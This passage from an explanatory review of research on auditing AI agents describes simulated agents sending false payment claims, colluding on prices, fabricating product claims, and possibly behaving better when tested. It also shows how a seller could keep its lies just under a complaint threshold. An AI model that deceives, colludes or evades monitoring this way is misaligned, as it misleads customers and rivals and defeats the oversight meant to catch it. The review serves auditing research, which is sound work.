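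The agents, which ran on 13 models, sent each other 2,583 emails. A language model classified the emails, and software compared their factual claims with the simulator's records. Of the emails, 12.6 per cent contained a false factual claim, manipulation, collusion or a threat. Two other language models gave similar figures of 11.5 and 10.4 per cent. About 65 per cent of the flagged emails contained false claims and 21 per cent involved collusion. In one case of collusion, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 invited a rival to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water.

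Most false claims were about past events, including 137 about payments and 70 about transfers of goods. The agents could have checked every payment claim in their bank records, and in 73 per cent of cases they had read those records within the previous simulated day. These agents had reason to believe that their claims were false, which meets the definition of deception given at the start, but they may have been confused. Summaries of the agents' reasoning were available for 131 emails with false factual claims, and none showed an explicit intention to mislead. This is weak evidence that the agents did not intend to mislead, because the summaries leave out some of the reasoning.

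It is also unclear how often these lies were profitable, because Li and colleagues classified emails only by their content. Agents with low stock had 1.58 times the odds of sending a flagged email, which could mean that they lied to obtain goods or that they checked less carefully under pressure. This association was weaker and not statistically significant when either of the other two models classified the emails. Falling revenue had no detectable effect.

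Whether an agent's email was flagged was most strongly associated with the other agent's behaviour. If a rival had recently sent an agent a flagged email, the odds that the agent's next email to that rival was flagged were 1.65 times as high. An auditor who tests an agent only with honest partners might therefore underestimate how often it would lie among dishonest ones.

### Measuring collusion inside a team

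Collusion is hard to recognise among agents that are supposed to cooperate. *Colosseum* addresses this by expressing the team's task as an optimisation problem. In one task, agents representing software engineers each choose a ticket to work on. The team scores higher for taking more tickets and higher-priority ones, and lower when the tickets require more effort or agents choose the same one.

If $F(x)$ is the team's score for a set of choices $x$, and $x^*$ is the best set, the team's regret is

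$$F(x^*) - F(x).$$

This measures the loss to the intended objective, whereas regret audits of sellers measure the profit a seller missed. Since each agent receives credit for part of the score, the auditor can also calculate each agent's individual regret, which is how much more credit it would have received by changing its own choice. The *coalition advantage* is the outsiders' average individual regret minus that of the suspected colluders.

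Suppose the best assignment scores 100 and the actual one scores 88, so the team's regret is 12. Two suspected colluders could have gained 1 and 2 by switching tickets, while the four outsiders could have gained 3, 4, 4 and 5. The coalition advantage is the outsiders' average minus the suspects' average, or $4 - 1.5 = 2.5$. An auditor needs both measures because two agents may do well without lowering the team's score.

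The main experiment gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel, without suggesting that they collude, and compared the results with those from the same tasks without the channel. The pair's advantage rose for 11 of 19 models. When the prompt told the pair to maximise their own joint reward, the advantage rose for 15.

The increase in 11 of the 19 models is weak evidence that the channel affected actions. If the channel had no effect and each model were equally likely to show an increase or a decrease, 11 or more would show an increase about a third of the time. Across all 19 models, the average advantage rose by 0.31, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.52 to 1.19, so the experiment did not establish any effect on actions.

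The private channel affected what the agents wrote. A language-model judge rated messages for collusion from 0 to 5, and the average rose by 0.51 (interval 0.35 to 0.71). On the simplest version of this scale, even a score of 2 means mild coordination that could be normal teamwork. The channel also gave the pair more room to communicate, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of secrecy from that of extra messages.

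The channel may have increased the pair's advantage for one model, GPT-4.1 mini. In 50 repetitions, the estimated increase was 2.18, with an interval from 0.07 to 4.30. The researchers chose this model because its earlier result was high, and they describe the finding as exploratory.

*Colosseum* also tested agents instructed to collude. Some planned in private to take the best tickets and steer others away, but then picked tickets that did not help them. For agents running on Kimi K2, choosing first made no significant difference, so they were not failing because others had already taken the good tickets. An auditor who read only the messages would have overestimated the harm, but the choices alone would not have revealed a plan that a more capable model might carry out.

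An agent's role also affected how much harm it could do. In a hospital task, coalitions that included the agent controlling shared supplies achieved their aims more reliably than coalitions of departments. An auditor with limited time could start with agents that control something the others need. Monitoring the private channel and checking agents' claims against shared records each significantly reduced collusion.

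### Certifying pricing agents by their behaviour

Companies may soon want to let language models set prices. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), a position paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that companies should first have to show that their agents compete. They would test the agents in simulated markets similar to those where the agents will operate. Regulators would assume that agents that reason step by step will collude unless such tests indicate otherwise.

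The argument rests on pricing experiments with agents running on DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model, in the same kind of market as the earlier simulations of Q-learning sellers. The agents tended to collude without any agreement, even when prompted not to. In earlier experiments, GPT-4 agents had needed a separate scratchpad to collude, but a reasoning model can use its own reasoning text.

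The researchers could also steer the agents towards very collusive or very competitive behaviour, and another language model could not tell the two apart from the agents' reasoning. The prompt and the reasoning text are therefore poor evidence of how an agent will price. Preliminary results suggest that developers can steer agents towards competitive prices and that the effect carries over to new situations, so developers might be able to meet a certification requirement.

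One objection is that a simulated market leaves out much of what makes collusion difficult, such as unknown demand and differences between firms. The position paper replies that real markets also have features that make collusion easier, such as predictable seasons and stable competitors. This doesn't settle which effect is larger. Li and colleagues cite a finding by Keppo and colleagues that collusion between language-model agents weakens when the agents are as varied as in real deployments. A certification test should therefore include different rival models as well as copies of the same one.

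Another objection is that human managers may lawfully follow a competitor's prices, so the requirement would hold machines to a stricter standard. The paper answers that the law tolerates this because people find it hard to sustain high prices without communicating, and that AI agents may not find it hard. This is a reasonable argument for different treatment, but it depends on AI agents being better than people at sustaining high prices this way in practice.

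Regulators could instead monitor companies after deployment. According to the paper, this is insufficient because agents can collude without leaving evidence of intent. Regret audits don't need such evidence, but they may need enormous logs and knowledge of costs. Testing agents before use and auditing their prices afterwards therefore seems better than doing either alone. A certificate would cover only the model, prompt and tools tested.

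### Penalising lies without knowing the truth

An operator can also try to make lying unprofitable. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) studies a marketplace where language-model agents write product listings and the platform cannot check their claims, such as that a product is waterproof. Models told to be honest but put under pressure to win sales still had fabrication rates of 63 to 80 per cent.

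The platform in this study sees only complaints, which sometimes come from satisfied buyers by mistake. It lowers a seller's reputation $r$, a number between 0 and 1, by

$$P = c\,(1+\lambda r)\,\max(0,\, D-\tau),$$

where $D$ is the complaint rate, $\tau$ is the rate that the platform ignores as noise, and $c$ sets the overall strength of the penalty. Sellers with lower reputations get fewer sales, and reputations recover gradually over time.

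Yang and colleagues used $\tau \approx 0.075$ and $\lambda \approx 3.6$. If 20 per cent of buyers complain, a seller with a reputation of 0.8 loses $0.485c$, while one with a reputation of 0.2 loses $0.215c$. The penalty is larger for trusted sellers because buyers check their claims less, so the same lie leads to fewer complaints.

Honest sellers kept all their sales under this penalty, compared with 91 per cent under a strong penalty that made no allowance for noise. Sellers that lied lost sales, so fewer buyers encountered their false claims.

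However, the penalty alone barely changed what the agents wrote. They became more honest only when Yang and colleagues also added a note to a seller's prompt after its reputation fell. In the note, they told the agent to watch its reputation and sales and to reconsider what might have reduced them, without mentioning honesty. A generic note added at the same moments had almost no effect. With the specific note and a memory of past penalties, fabrication rates fell by about 60 percentage points for the two open-weight models tested and by 17 and 34 points for the two closed ones.

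Making honesty more profitable was not enough to make the agents honest, as with the models that underbid in second-price auctions. The platform controls the penalty, but the owner of each selling agent controls its prompt. An owner who is losing sales would at least have a reason to add such a note.

A seller that knows the threshold can also limit its lies just enough to avoid the penalty. Suppose 60 per cent of misled buyers complain and 5 per cent of the others do. If a fraction $h$ of buyers are misled, the expected complaint rate is $0.05 + 0.55h$, so the seller can mislead about 4.5 per cent of its buyers before the expected rate reaches the 7.5 per cent threshold. If misled buyers rarely complain, the seller can lie much more.

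The platform also has to estimate how many complaints are noise. Yang and colleagues suggest basing this estimate on the sellers with the fewest complaints, which works best when many sellers are nearly honest. In a market where most agents fabricate, the threshold might be too lenient. Yang and colleagues leave collusion between sellers for future work.

### What a clean test leaves open

In KnownLieBench, GPT-5.5 told no lies under the business incentive in up to 192 scored conversations. Even if these were independent random samples of its real work, a model that lied in 1.5 per cent of conversations would tell no lies in about one such test out of 20. That model would lie in about 15,000 of a million similar conversations. The evidence is weaker than this calculation assumes, because the test repeats 64 cases with customers of different trust levels and covers only English-language customer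 service.

Like queries to a mechanism, behavioural tests can find a fault but cannot show that none exists. Messages with no sign of collusion do not prove that agents are coordinating honestly either, because agents can coordinate in ways that do not appear in their messages.

The judge can also make mistakes. *Colosseum* compared its language-model judge with three people who rated 36 conversations. The judge and the raters agreed fairly well on whether collusion had occurred, with a rank correlation of 0.67, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They agreed less on two questions about influencing or manipulating other agents, with correlations of 0.37 and 0.42. An auditor can rely more on findings of lying that software confirms against records, and should have people check a sample of the other judgments.

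A more serious difficulty is that a model may notice it is being tested and behave better than it would in real use. Monitoring after deployment could catch some of what such a test misses. But the UK AI Security Institute, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), reports signs from its pre-release testing that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

The bias could also go the other way, because an agent that believes it is playing a game may lie more freely than it would with real customers. *Colosseum* did not measure whether its agents suspected a test. Auditors can make tests more realistic by using the same tools, records and message formats as the deployed system, and can then compare the results with logs from real use. If an agent is much more honest in the test than in the logs, the auditor should not rely on the test.
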